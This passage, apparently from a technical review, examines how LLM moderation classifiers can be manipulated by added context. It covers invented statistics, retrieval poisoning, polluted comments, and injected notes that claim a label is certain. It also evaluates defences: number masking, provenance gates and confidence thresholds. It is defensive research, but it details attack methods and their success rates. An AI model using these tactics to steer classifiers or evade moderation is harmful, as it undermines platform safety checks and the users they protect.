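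Other results also suggest that the value matters. Owusu and colleagues used a control prompt with Xs in place of the slot machine's number, which was in effect a masked prompt. Replacing the Xs with a high number clearly raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) added irrelevant sentences to maths problems. In every model, sentences with numbers reduced accuracy more than sentences without numbers, which hardly affected most models. But a model solving a maths problem has reason to use every number it is given, unlike a model applying a moderation rule.

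### Finding the numbers and who supplied them

Masking starts with finding every number, including those written as words. Aarnes and Setty masked numbers to test fact-checking models. They used a standard language-processing tool to mark quantities, rankings, percentages, amounts of money, times and dates, and a second tool to turn spelled-out numbers into digits. They then checked the altered claims by hand, which a platform could not do for every post.

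A language model can also mark the numbers. *Detecting Manipulated Contents Using Knowledge-Grounded Inference* (2025) prompts a model to put parentheses around every quantity, percentage, year and date in a statement, along with names and places. A model may recognise unusual phrasing that a fixed pattern would miss, but it has to read the author's text, so misleading context could steer it too.

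A system that masks numbers could miss quantities written in words, such as "nearly nine in ten" or "a dozen". Masking of personal data has failed in a similar way. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical-support assistant at a government agency whose developers used text patterns and a dictionary of 417 user names to replace user names, project codes and other identifiers with typed placeholders. One pass made 64,701 replacements across 81% of the support tickets, and a check found no remaining text that matched the target patterns. The assistant still reproduced a technician's full name in response to a test question, because the dictionary contained user names but not the full names that people write in email headers and signatures.

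A system can also mask too much. The same developers had to protect organisations named after rivers and villages from masking, because some of those names are also surnames. Numbers appear in names too, and a post about 9/11 or a Boeing 747 would be hard to understand without them.

Numbers in images need masking too, because a printed rating strongly influenced the image-reading models in Shalankin's experiment. The operator has to find the numbers in a picture and cover them in the copy that goes to the classifier. A bar chart may still convey the comparison through the heights of its bars.

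The second step is to decide who supplied each number, and the safest guide is the field it came from. If an author types "40,000 likes" into a post, the author supplied that number, even if the platform's own counter also shows 40,000. Figures in replies and reports come from other users, who may have their own reasons to influence the classifier's label, so an operator would probably want to mask those too. The system has to record the source when the text arrives, because Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker who can add text without a source label to the record defeats any defence based on the text's source.

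Numbers from the platform can stay visible, but they can lower accuracy if they are wrong. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) told Jev what share of cases belonged to each category. Correct shares raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points in one run but did not help in another. When Bodner assigned the shares to the wrong categories, accuracy was 6.2 to 6.8 points lower than with the correct ones, and with the previous year's shares it was 11.5 points lower. An operator who tells a classifier that 20% of similar posts break a rule therefore needs a recent measurement.

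### Deleting, replacing or rounding

The third step is to replace the numbers, and the method determines what the classifier can still learn about them.

| Method | The survey sentence afterwards | What remains visible |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "found that of residents feel safer" | A gap in the sentence |
| One # for each digit | "found that ##% of residents feel safer" | The number of digits |
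| Typed placeholder | "found that PERCENTAGE of residents feel safer" | The kind of number |
| Rounding | "found that about 90% of residents feel safer" | The approximate size |

Deleting numbers leaves broken sentences and can change their meaning. "Fewer than 5 residents objected" becomes "fewer than residents objected", which a model might interpret in several ways. Replacing each digit with # shows how long the number was, so the classifier can still tell a crowd of 50,000 from a crowd of 50. A typed placeholder, such as [COUNT], avoids both problems.

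Replacing details with placeholders may also stop a model from copying them. *RAGAL* reports that masking unexpectedly improved its assistant's answers, because the assistant no longer copied details from old cases into new ones. Likewise, a classifier rating a post's severity can't copy a score that has been masked.

Separate placeholders such as PERCENTAGE-A and PERCENTAGE-B preserve the structure of a sentence about a rise from 4% to 9%. But if equal values share a placeholder, an author can still change the masked text by making two numbers equal. An author could also type PERCENTAGE into a post, so the operator should use a marker that users cannot enter. The prompt should explain what the marker means, or the model may mistake it for a blank in an unfinished template.

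Rounding protects least, because an author who invents a statistic mainly chooses its size. It also has a cost for honest authors. When Aarnes and Setty replaced exact figures in true claims with correct approximations, the share that GPT-4o accepted fell from 80% to 69%, and for Llama 3.3 70B it fell from 87% to 72%. (The rounded set contained fewer claims, so the comparison is approximate.)

For some rules, the operator could work out the one fact that matters and show the classifier only that. If a rule depends on whether somebody is an adult, "15" can become AGE-UNDER-18. The author can then affect the label only by giving an age on the other side of 18.

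### What masking guarantees

The last step is to classify the masked post. Let x be the original input, M(x) the input after masking, and f the classifier. If x and x′ are two versions of a post that differ only in the masked values, then

M(x) = M(x′), and therefore f(M(x)) = f(M(x′))

After masking, the classifier receives the same text whether the author wrote 87%, 51% or 3%, so the choice of number cannot affect the label. A nondeterministic classifier may still give different labels on different runs, but the probability of each label stays the same. This holds for any model, even if an attacker adapts the number to earlier results. Telling the model in the prompt to ignore statistics does not guarantee this, because the statistics are still in its input.

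The guarantee covers only values that the system masks. If it masks "87%" but misses "87 in every 100", the author can use the second form. The value also has to be absent from everything else the classifier reads, such as an image or a link preview. In the fact-checking tests, models often filled in masked numbers from the evidence beside them.

A model may also guess a masked number from the words around it. *An Empirical Investigation of Contextualized Number Prediction* (2020) trained models to do this. Such a guess does not break the guarantee, because the model would make the same guess whatever number was under the mask. But the author can choose surrounding words that suggest a high figure.

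### What an author can still do

Suppose p(none) is the probability of a violation without the survey sentence, p(masked) the probability with the sentence but no figure, and p(full) the probability for the complete post. The total effect of the sentence then splits into two parts:

p(none) − p(full) = [p(none) − p(masked)] + [p(masked) − p(full)]

Masking removes the second part, which is the effect of the figure. The first part remains, and for moderation its size is unknown.

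An author can avoid numbers by writing "most residents" or "complaints have doubled". In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), typed decision models judged which of two responses was better. A claim that a majority favoured one response raised the probability that the median model gave that response by 0.10. The rise was 0.17 to 0.20 for Jev, depending on the prompt format, and up to 0.26 for a model called Clef. An operator could mask words for quantities too, but a hate-speech rule often depends on those words, for example to distinguish "all Veldanians steal" from "some Veldanians steal".

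The presence of a statistic may matter even when its value is hidden. Laubrock found that including a sentence about the base rate changed how readily models called a text AI-generated. The average change was 0.42 standard deviations of the evidence, the unit used in signal detection theory. The models' ability to tell AI text from human text changed much less, by 0.13. The sentence contained a figure, so the result doesn't directly measure the effect of a masked sentence. Still, an author might gain by adding several statistics, since a post full of placeholders could look well supported.

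Masking also leaves "a council survey" in place, so the text still appears authoritative. This does not always help the author. In the comparison of two responses, adding a citation lowered a response's probability by 0.12 to 0.17 for the median model, whereas false claims of authority were among the most effective attacks in *JevAdvBench*. Authors can still use flawed arguments, as well as background details like those that Xu and colleagues used, which need not contain numbers.

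### Comparing the answers with and without numbers

An operator that doesn't want to discard numbers completely can run the classifier twice, once on the post as written and once with its numbers masked. If the two probabilities differ by more than a chosen margin, the operator sends the post to a moderator. Otherwise it acts on the masked result.

The probabilities below are made up to illustrate this. As before, the call to keep Veldanians out of the pool scores 0.82 on its own and 0.25 with the survey sentence, and the platform reviews posts that score between 0.3 and 0.7. It now also reviews any post whose two scores differ by more than 0.15.

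| Invented case | As written | Masked | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool post, where the figure has most of the effect | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.51 | A moderator reviews it |
| Pool post, where the words have most of the effect | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.03 | It stays up, wrongly |
| "87 people swam in the town pool today" | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | It stays up, correctly |

In the first case, the figure accounts for 0.51 of the total fall of 0.57. Masking alone would have removed the post without involving a moderator. In the second case, the figure accounts for only 0.03, and neither version of the defence helps.

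Acting on the masked result preserves part of the guarantee. A number can send a post to review, but it can't turn an automatic removal into an automatic approval. If the platform acted on the unmasked result, an author could shift the score by up to 0.15 without triggering the check, enough to move a post from 0.42, which gets a review, to 0.28, which doesn't. In both versions, someone could try to overload moderators by using numbers to create large differences between the two results.

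The comparison should use probabilities, not just labels. In one of the tests by Imperatrice and colleagues, describing outcomes as losses instead of gains raised Jev's probability for the riskier option by 34 percentage points on average. Jev switched to that option in only 3% of responses, so comparing only the chosen answers would have missed almost all of this shift.

The margin also has to be larger than the model's ordinary variation. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that repeating a prompt changed the probability by at most 0.013 on average for seven typed decision models, but by 0.10 for Solar. A margin of 0.15 would be far above the average change for most of these models, but only 0.05 above it for Solar. Chosen answers can also change between identical runs. Tang and Zheng cite a study in which up to 1.33% of Jev's decisions changed, and in Bodner's repeats up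 to 3.2% did. Wang and colleagues, whose defence also compares two queries, suggest repeating queries or fixing the model's random seed to reduce this noise.

A placeholder might change the score of an honest post because it is unusual text. The operator would have to run both passes on honest posts to learn how often that happens, and there seem to be no published figures.

If masking a number barely changes the probability, the platform learns only that the number had little effect on the label, not that it is correct. *PaperAnchor* (2026) gave language-model reviewers 60 scientific papers and altered five numbers in each so that they contradicted the rest of the text. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values, but the scores barely fell. Deleting the five numbers lowered the scores slightly less than making them wrong did.

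### When the number decides the case

Some rules depend on exactly the information that masking removes.

| Subject of the rule | What masking would hide |
|---|---|
| Dangerous medical advice | Whether the post recommends 2 tablets or 40 |
| Protection of minors | Whether the person described is 15 or 25 |
| Overpriced resale | Whether a £40 ticket is on offer for £45 or £400 |
| Threats | The date and time that turn a vague threat into a specific one |
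| Hate symbols | The number 88, which neo-Nazis use for "Heil Hitler" |
| False statistics | The figure that the classifier has to assess |

Masking can leave a classifier unable to detect false statistics. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026), a benchmark of financial misinformation, has a category in which the false version of a news item changes all the figures but keeps the same companies, events and direction of change. If nothing else differs, the two versions become identical after masking. A deterministic classifier must then give both the same label, so it gets exactly one of each pair right, an accuracy of 50%. Improving the model cannot raise that accuracy, because the limit follows from the same equation as the guarantee.

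In other cases masking removes only part of the evidence. A threat that names the pool and a weapon is still recognisable without its date, though a moderator may treat it as less urgent. But if a platform masks every number for every rule, authors who discover this can write the forbidden part of a post in digits, and the classifier won't see it.

### Masking for one question and not another

A platform can avoid much of this drawback by masking the numbers for some questions and not others. For each rule, the operator decides in advance whether a different number could ever change the correct label. No survey result makes the call for exclusion acceptable, so the classifier gets the masked copy of the post for the question about exclusion. It gets the original for the question about medical advice, because the correct label may depend on the dose. An invented statistic can then still mislead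 the classifier about medical advice, but not about exclusion.

Masking has been applied selectively before. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) describes a system that generates text without revealing who wrote the original. It can mask numbers along with links, hashtags, emojis and similar features. On Reddit posts, masking reduced the privacy risk but made the text less useful. The researchers therefore used masking for some tasks involving tweet-like text, where such features often carry little meaning, but not for their main Reddit and blog tests.

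With a typed decision model such as Jev, the masked and unmasked copies need separate requests, because all the questions in one request refer to the same state. If that state contained both copies, the number would be in the input for the question meant to be answered without it.

The operator should decide whether to mask numbers for each rule, not for each post. If a model reads a number before deciding whether it matters, the value can influence whether the system masks it, so masking no longer guarantees that the value can't affect the label. A short list of exceptions weakens this guarantee in the same way. If 88 always stays visible, an author can't affect the label by choosing between 86 and 87, but can by choosing between 87 and 88.

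Hate codes complicate masking because they may fall under the same rule as the call for exclusion. The operator could mask the numbers for the main question and ask separately, with the numbers visible, whether the post contains a code. The classifier would then have to distinguish a code from a house number. Paschalides and colleagues found that splitting a judgment this way can also reduce accuracy.

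Deciding number by number what to mask would preserve more information. *ReCoPII* (2026) trained classifiers to decide from the surrounding text whether to mask or keep an item of personal data. Training on its examples instead of an existing style of data reduced over-masking (masking items that should stay) by 5.7 to 8.8 percentage points, but made no clear difference to leakage (leaving sensitive items visible). In moderation, the author also writes the surrounding text, and could word it to make a number seem necessary.

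When a number has to stay visible, the operator can try other ways to limit its influence. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) asked models to restate the anchor before answering, which reduced anchoring on all five test questions. The effect was modest and not statistically significant, and anchoring increased in DeepSeek-V3.

A platform that trains its own model can also train it on claims with altered numbers. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) found that ordinary training on fact-checking data taught Qwen3 models to confirm claims without checking their numbers. Training on claims with altered numbers made accuracy on them nearly perfect, even for small models, and examples with masked or spelled-out numbers were essential to that result. In all of these tests, the models received correct evidence, which moderation classifiers usually lack.

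## Checking the quality and the source of context

Masking hides an author's numbers whether they are true or false. A quality check instead tests whether each piece of context is relevant, supported and reliable before the classifier runs, and only context that passes may influence the label. The check can also cover arguments and background details, which masking leaves in place. But a model has to read the author's words to do the check, and the author can write them so that they pass.

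### Four checks before classification

The platform first has to separate the context from the content being judged. This is easy for replies, bios and reports, which arrive in separate fields. In the pool post, a model has to identify the call to keep Veldanians out as the content and the council survey as context. A separate model that does not choose the label can then examine each piece of context.

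| Check | What the checker has to establish | Result for the 87% survey | How an author can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether the context could change the answer to the policy question | Fails, because no survey result makes the exclusion acceptable | Tie the context to the wording of the rule |
| Outside support | Whether an independent source confirms it | Fails if the search finds no such survey | Plant a source, or pick a favourable true figure |
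| Consistency | Whether it contradicts the post or known facts | Passes | Write context that fits the post |
| No suggested answer | Whether it names, demands or argues for a label | Passes | Leave the classifier to draw the conclusion |

The operator also has to decide what happens when context fails a check. Deleting it from a post is risky. If a checker removed the line saying that the words about Veldanians came from a shameful leaflet, the post would change from a condemnation to a call for exclusion. Sending the post to a moderator avoids this but adds work.

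Researchers do not seem to have published a test of all four checks together on a moderation task, but they have tested models and retrieval systems that do similar jobs.

### How each checker can be deceived

Models that rate search results perform something like a relevance check. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) added the words of a search query to unrelated passages. GPT-4 mostly graded these passages 1 (marginally relevant) instead of the correct 0. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) found that two other relevance judges largely resisted added keywords but were highly vulnerable to inserted sentences. These results are only suggestive for moderation, where a checker compares context with a rule instead of a query. But an author can usually read a summary of the platform's rules and use their vocabulary.

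To look for outside support, a model extracts the claim and writes a search query, a retrieval system returns passages from a chosen collection, and a second model decides whether they support the claim, refute it or leave it open. A search of the council's website would probably find nothing about the Veldanian survey. The checker could then ignore the figure, but it would also ignore an honest author's figure from a genuine survey that the council never put online.

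An attacker who can add pages to the collection has more options. In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) planted up to five false passages per claim in offline copies of four fact-checking collections, using claims that GPT-4o had judged correctly from genuine evidence. With five planted passages per claim and ten passages retrieved, at least half of what the checker read was genuine, yet 11 language models gave the attacker's chosen verdict on 75% of claims on average. One planted passage per claim, in a collection of 5.4 million, misled Llama 3.3 70B on 58% of general-knowledge claims.

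One obvious defence, having the checker judge each passage separately and take a majority vote, raised the attack's success rate by 21.3 percentage points on average. A genuine passage often contains only part of the answer, so it may not produce a verdict by itself, whereas the planted passages did.

The attack also worked better when less genuine knowledge was available. It succeeded on 52% of claims that GPT-4o could judge correctly both with and without retrieved evidence, but on 98% of claims that it could not settle either way. An invented survey in a small town resembles the second group, because nobody has written anything true about it. *Fact2Fiction* (2025) reports success rates of 42.4% and 46.0% against two fact-checking systems after poisoning 1% of the evidence base.

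A collection limited to official statistics and established publishers should be harder to poison. A real system could also use the publisher and date of each passage, which the checkers in the *ADMIT* experiments did not have.

True evidence placed beside a false document improves decisions but may not cancel the false document's effect. In *Poisoned into Action*, Wu, Chang and Yan (2026) had Jev choose actions in simulated document-release and security tasks where the right choice depended on the meaning of a code. When the input contained a false explanation of the code, Jev chose wrongly in 119 of 120 trials without the correct explanation and in 55 of 120 with it. When a neutral text replaced the false explanation, Jev chose wrongly in 60 of 120 trials without the correct explanation and in none with it. The false explanation therefore raised the error rate by about 49 percentage points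 without the correct explanation and by about 46 points with it.

Consistency is easier to fake. A checker might notice that a bio describing a local journalist conflicts with the account's stated country, but the council survey doesn't contradict the call for exclusion. Attackers can also concede inconvenient facts. In one *ADMIT* example, passages that flatly denied Amsterdam was the Dutch capital failed, while one that accepted it was the capital under the constitution and argued from there succeeded.

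Models are fairly good at detecting explicitly suggested answers. Wang and colleagues used a verifier model to reject comments that broke the limits of their fact-invariance test, including its ban on dictating an answer. On 30 labelled test comments, the verifier rejected all 20 violations, but also 3 of the 10 acceptable comments. Comments that passed the verifier during the attack still flipped about a third of Jev's correct decisions.

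Wang and colleagues also tested a filter that discarded comments whenever Jev judged that an entry changed or reinterpreted the rule. It blocked 49 of 75 previously successful attacks. When the attack ran again with the filter in place, it flipped 8 of 60 decisions, compared with 21 without the filter. Six of those eight successes used other kinds of argument. They did not measure how many helpful comments the filter would discard.

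### Context that misleads without an attacker

Context can cause errors even when nobody intends it to. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash write a factual background paragraph for each of 21,480 tweets. A small neural network trained on labelled examples, rather than a prompted classifier, then classified each tweet together with its background.

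The best version scored a macro-F1 of 0.75, against 0.72 for the same type of network without context, so the context helped on balance. But the network with context missed 158 hateful posts (3.6% of the test set) that the other had caught, and flagged 187 harmless posts (4.4%) that the other had passed. Two separately trained networks would disagree about some posts anyway, so the context may not have caused all 345 errors.

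Many of the missed posts were short and openly hateful. The average tweet had 17 tokens (words or parts of words) and the average background had 78, so a calm explanation could outweigh a brief threat. One missed post called for killing the members of a religion. Its background accurately described the post as supporting violence and noted that many definitions count such calls as hate speech.

That background would probably have passed checks for relevance, outside support and consistency. It did suggest an answer, but that answer was correct. Checking the context alone can't detect this kind of error, because the error comes from combining good context with the post.

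In the false positives, the background often had the opposite effect. One harmless post warned that joining a far-right movement ruins people's lives. The background described the movement's hateful ideology, and the network labelled the warning as hateful. An operator who supplies honest background about extremist groups could therefore make a classifier more likely to flag posts that criticise them.

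Some bad context is easier to catch. An older method, which looked up names in Wikipedia, attached an explanation of trump cards to a post about Donald Trump. A relevance check should reject that explanation. The method scored 0.70, slightly worse than using no context.

How the network received the context also affected the score. Representing the post and its background separately gave the score of 0.75, while joining them as one text gave 0.73. Two methods that blended them more deeply, including one in which a language model rewrote the post, scored 0.71. A prompted classifier usually receives everything as one text, so an operator should compare its labels with and without added background before relying on that background. Brook and Markov call for ways to validate generated context and for human review of high-impact decisions.

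### Polluted comments

Comments under a post can help a classifier, for example when readers point out that a story is false, but they also let other people influence the label. In *On the Risk of Evidence Pollution for Malicious Social Text Detection*, Wan, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested 13 ways of manipulating comments, using ten datasets of fake news, hate speech, rumours and sarcasm. Some methods removed or repeated existing comments, and others used a language model to rephrase them or write new ones.

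New comments lowered performance the most, in the worst case cutting one specialised detector's F1 score by 14.4% of its original value. Repeating a genuine comment five times cut the score by 12.2%, so checking each comment for truth would not have been enough. ChatGPT, prompted without training, lost up to 13.1%, but its changes are hard to interpret because it was right on fewer than 40% of items in three of the datasets before any manipulation.

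Comments also helped some detectors surprisingly little. BERT, a small trained language model, was 0.78% more accurate with genuine comments than without any, but up to 9.6% less accurate when the comments were polluted. By those averages, BERT would do better without comments once attackers had polluted the comments on about one post in twelve.

A relevance check could have favoured the attackers, because the manipulated comments scored higher than the genuine ones on an automatic measure of similarity to the post. People often wander off topic, while a language model told to write about a post usually stays on topic. Human judges did not reliably prefer the originals either, and in one small comparison they chose the rephrased comment in 14 of 29 cases.

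Wan, Luo and colleagues compared three defences:

| Defence | How it works | Result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting machine-written comments | A second model finds comments that a language model wrote | Nearly perfect with training on similar comments, much weaker on other kinds | New writing methods, and short comments for detectors without training |
| Voting | The detector judges the post with separate groups of comments and takes a majority vote | Small gains on some datasets, losses on others | Each group needs another run |
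| Updating the detector | Experts correct some mistakes and the detector trains on them | The most effective of the three | Needs new labels, equal to about 6–7% of the original training data |

The detector of machine-written text shows how much such results depend on familiar attacks. Its AUC (50 is chance, 100 is perfect) was above 99 on comments like those in its training data, but averaged 68 on rephrased comments after it was trained on newly generated ones. Detecting machine-written text is also a poor substitute for checking quality, since an honest person may use a language model to write a true comment.

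Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025) later took the third approach in *CogniDir*, generating comments that distorted facts, confused the logic or manipulated emotions. Adding such comments to posts in a Chinese fake-news dataset reduced the F1 score of Qwen2.5-32B, a general language model, from 0.831 to 0.282. Across three datasets, attacks on the researchers' own detector succeeded most often with emotional manipulation (28.3%) and least often with distorted facts (20.6%). Searching for outside support addresses only distorted facts, the least successful of the three, because an emotional appeal may contain nothing to verify.

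Their defence trains the detector on all three kinds of comment and adjusts the mixture as training proceeds. After each round, it gives each kind a vulnerability score s, which depends on how accurate the detector was and how much probability it gave to the correct labels. The next share for kind j is

share(j) = (s(j) + 1) / Σ (s(k) + 1)

where the sum runs over all three kinds. If the scores were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, the shares would be 28%, 33% and 39%, so the weakest area gets the most practice without crowding out the others.

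On the same Chinese dataset, this training raised the detector's score on manipulated comments from 0.792 to 0.945, close to its 0.955 on the original comments. On an English dataset with only 55 test posts, the score rose from 0.552 to 0.812. But the same three language models wrote the comments for both training and testing, and Tong and colleagues did not test comments from other models or real attackers. Operators who rent a prompted classifier also usually can't retrain it this way.

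### How the Provenance Gate works

Provenance is the record of who supplied each part of the input. Wang and colleagues propose the Provenance Gate, which uses that record instead of assessing the content of the comments. The gate follows their definition of manipulation, under which only an authorised change in the facts may change a decision.

The input has three parts. The record r is the original case, A contains entries from authorised sources, and U contains entries from everyone else. The gate then works as follows:

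1. The classifier decides on the record alone, before any entries arrive.
2. It decides again with all the entries, using r, A and U.
3. The gate removes U and asks for a decision on r and A. This is the trusted decision.
4. If the authorised entries have changed the original decision, the gate checks whether they changed the facts or the rule. It asks this as a second question in the same request and sends the case to a person unless the model gives at least a 50% probability that the rule is unchanged.
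5. Otherwise, the gate returns the trusted decision. If the decision with all entries was different, outsiders caused the difference, so the gate holds that change and reports it.

If the trusted answer lies exactly on the boundary between two decisions, the gate sends the case to a person.

Take a short post about the pool that a classifier considers harmless. The moderator in these invented cases is an authorised source, and other users are not:

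| Entries after the post | Decision with all entries | Trusted decision | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users argue that the post is a coded insult | Violation | No violation | Leaves the post up and reports the difference |
| A moderator confirms that a phrase in it is a coded insult | Violation | Violation | Accepts the change |
| The moderator confirms it, but users argue that it is harmless | No violation | Violation | Accepts the moderator's change and holds the users' influence |

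The last row shows why the gate always needs the trusted decision. To save compute, the gate could obtain it only when the decision with all entries differed from the original. In that row both were "no violation", so the gate would not detect that the users had cancelled a legitimate correction.

The application has usually made the first two decisions already, so the gate adds at most one query. When there are no authorised entries, the trusted decision is the same as the original one, and the gate adds no queries.

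The proof follows from what each query contains. Let g be the gate's output, and let U and U′ be any two sets of unauthorised entries. The original decision depends only on r. The trusted decision and the question about the rule depend only on r and A. Since the output depends on nothing else,

g(r, A, U) = g(r, A, U′)

Outsiders can change the decision made with all entries, but that decision affects only whether the gate reports a held change. Better arguments don't help them, even if they know exactly how the gate works.

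The proof assumes that identical inputs produce identical answers and that the application labels every source correctly. It does not guarantee accuracy, because the gate returns the classifier's mistake if the classifier misjudges the record and authorised entries.

In practice, the label is the same as if the operator had deleted every unauthorised entry. The decision with all entries adds only a warning. That warning could be useful, because a held change may come from a user who has noticed a real error, which an authorised reviewer can then confirm. But if a platform reviewed every held change, outsiders could create work for its moderators.

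### Results on attacks and genuine updates

The gate blocked all 75 successful attacks on Jev that Wang and colleagues replayed, holding 74 changes and sending one borderline case to a person. It also blocked all 225 replayed attacks on five other decision models. These results are less impressive than they look, because the classifier had answered every case correctly before the comments were added and the gate ignores the comments.

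A more informative test is whether the gate lets genuine updates through. Wang and colleagues wrote 18 records for which a program could calculate the correct answer, each with one authorised change in the facts, and 42 unauthorised entries. Jev followed 11.9% of the unauthorised entries without the gate and none with it, and the gate accepted every authorised change. With the smallest model, Kev (0.8 billion parameters), the gate held or escalated 45.5% of the authorised changes because the model misclassified them as changes to the rule. The test was small, and its rules were much clearer than most moderation policies.

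A similar gate in *Poisoned into Action* had a higher cost. It removed each untrusted source in turn, repeated the search for documents and allowed Jev's action only if every new decision matched the original. Unlike the Provenance Gate, it refused to act when they differed. The researchers tested it on 20 tasks, three times each:

| Input and gate | Correct actions | Wrong actions | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
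| Untampered, no gate | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Untampered, original gate | 44 | 0 | 16 |
| Untampered, repaired gate | 56 | 0 | 4 |
| Attacked, no gate | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Attacked, original or repaired gate | 49 | 0 | 11 |

Under attack, the original gate stopped the only wrong action but also withheld 10 of the 59 correct ones. On untampered inputs it withheld 16 of 60 actions. Twelve of those 16 refusals came from a design error. When no untrusted source was present, the gate had nothing to compare and treated this as a failed comparison. Wu, Chang and Yan fixed the error without new model calls, which left four refusals. One wrong action is far too few to measure the gate's protection, but the withheld actions show that an operator should count lost correct decisions as well as blocked attacks.

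### Replies and reports, but not the post itself

On a moderation platform, the Provenance Gate suits material that other people attach to a post. The post is treated as the record, replies and user reports as unauthorised entries, and notes from verified moderators as authorised ones. This would stop a rival from getting a harmless post removed by filling the report form with persuasive arguments.

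It would also stop the false reviewer notes that Lu and colleagues tested, if the platform could tell them from real ones. The platform therefore has to verify who wrote a note when it arrives, because anyone can write that a note comes from a trained annotator.

The gate does not solve the problem of the post's own author, who wrote the record that the gate falls back on. If the operator treats the author as authorised, the council survey stays in the trusted input and can lower the score as before. If the operator treats the author as unauthorised and removes everything they wrote, the classifier has to estimate

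P(y = 1 | instruction; policy)

with no post at all. This probability is the same for a call to exclude Veldanians and a question about the pool's opening hours. The guarantee still holds, but the label is useless.

Removing only the suspicious sentences would again require a model to judge content. The model would have to decide which sentences were context, and the author could write them to influence that decision. Source labels can't separate the survey from the call for exclusion, because the same person entered both in the same field.

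The operator can partly solve this by separating the post from the account details, which have their own fields in the prompt that Liu and colleagues describe. If the gate treats the account details as unauthorised, a false claim in a bio can't excuse a post that breaks a rule. But this also excludes true explanations. Someone who collects hateful posts to criticise them may say so only in their bio, and the classifier would have to judge each quotation without knowing that.

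Masking avoids the empty input by removing only numbers and keeping the rest. It works on text from anyone, including the post's author, while the gate removes all content from certain people, including their numbers, arguments and background details. With either defence, the label can't depend on what was removed.

For the question about exclusion, an operator can use the gate to remove replies, reports and account details, then use masking to hide the figure in the post. The rest of the author's words could still influence the label. A quality check might catch some misleading words, but only by reading text that the author wrote.

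## Prompt rules, second opinions and confidence thresholds

Masking and the Provenance Gate both withhold part of the input from the classifier. Other defences leave the post intact, so the classifier loses no information it might need. An operator can use the prompt to tell the classifier to treat the post as untrusted, run a separate detector to look for planted instructions, have a second model repeat the judgment, or use a confidence gate to send doubtful answers to a moderator. But researchers have mostly tested these defences against commands and forged verdicts, which differ in important ways from an invented survey.

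### Setting a confidence gate

*Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test and covers several of these defences at once. It used three general language models (GPT-6 Luna, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash) and two typed decision models (Microsoft-Decision-1 and Jev 1.14, a newer version than the one in the earlier studies). The two tasks were to sort news articles into four topics and to decide whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative.

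The attack added a short note to the text. The plain version is made to look like the result of an editors' check and names a wrong label, drawn at random. A stronger version adds one sentence with a claim that this label is certain and a request to give it full probability. An attacker can write either version without querying the model. An answer counts as tampered here if the model switched to the label named in the note.

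A confidence gate looks only at the probabilities that come back. If p_max is the probability of the most likely label, the gate raises an alarm when

1 − p_max > τ

With two labels, the review band from 0.3 to 0.7 is a gate of this kind, because it catches every answer with a p_max below 0.7. To choose τ, Yao and colleagues ran each system on n untampered texts, sorted the values of 1 − p_max from smallest to largest, and took the one at position

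⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the acceptable false alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 texts and a target of 5%, this is position 96. A new untampered text from the same source then raises a false alarm with a probability of at most 5%, averaged over the samples that the operator might have drawn. The method needs no examples of attacks and no correct labels, so a platform could use it on ordinary posts.

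### Why good ranking can go with poor detection

The confidence gate missed many tampered answers, even though low confidence was an excellent warning sign as measured by AUROC. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen tampered answer is less confident than a randomly chosen untampered one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On news articles, with fifteen injected texts pooled, it was 0.92 or 0.93 on all five systems. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the gate still missed between 36% and 73% of the tampered answers that the plain note caused on the three language models.

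An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a classifier's p_max is 0.99 for 920 of 1,000 untampered articles, between 0.50 and 0.70 for the other 80, and 0.75 for every tampered article. Each tampered article then has a lower p_max than 920 of the 1,000 untampered ones, so the AUROC is 0.92. But a gate that flags any article with a p_max of 0.75 or lower also flags 80 untampered articles, which is a false alarm rate of 8%. If the operator can accept only 5%, the cut-off has to drop below 0.70, and the gate misses every tampered article.

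The AUROC averages over all possible false alarm rates, including ones that no platform could accept. In the first news test, the actual confidence cut-offs for the language models were between 0.62 and 0.72. Few articles received answers with confidence that low, and many tampered answers had confidence above the cut-offs.

The table gives the results of the larger news test, which used 500 articles to set the threshold and 400 others to measure the outcome.

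| System | Plain note succeeds | Gate misses | Note claiming certainty succeeds | Gate misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 65% | 36% | 100% | 95% |
| Kimi-K3 | 31% | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 30% | 53% | 100% | 99% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 1% | 2 of 2 | 75% | 77% |
| Jev 1.14 | 10% | 68% | 16% | 59% |

On the language models, the extra sentence made the note succeed almost every time. It also made the wrong answers confident, with a median p_max of 0.96 to 0.99 in the first test. On GPT-6 Luna, the share of articles whose label changed without an alarm rose from 23% to 95%. Doubling the permitted false-alarm rate to 10% barely helped, as the gate still missed 86% to 100% of these wrong answers across the two news tests. On film reviews, it missed 98% to 100% at the 5% false-alarm target, and on two of the three models, low confidence no longer distinguished tampered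 answers from untampered ones better than chance.

The attack can work without mentioning probabilities. In the first news test, a bare statement that the label was certain raised the missed share from 54–73% to 67–91%. A sentence that also ruled out the other categories raised it to 99–100%.

The gate's performance against the plain note also depended heavily on which articles set the threshold. On GPT-6 Luna, it missed 67% in the first test, which used 100 articles for calibration, and 36% in the larger one. Because the two tests used different articles, Yao and colleagues also repeatedly drew 100 calibration articles from the larger test's 500 and kept the rest of the test fixed. In 95% of the draws, the gate missed between 24% and 64%. An operator who calibrates once on 100 posts therefore has little idea how much the gate will miss.

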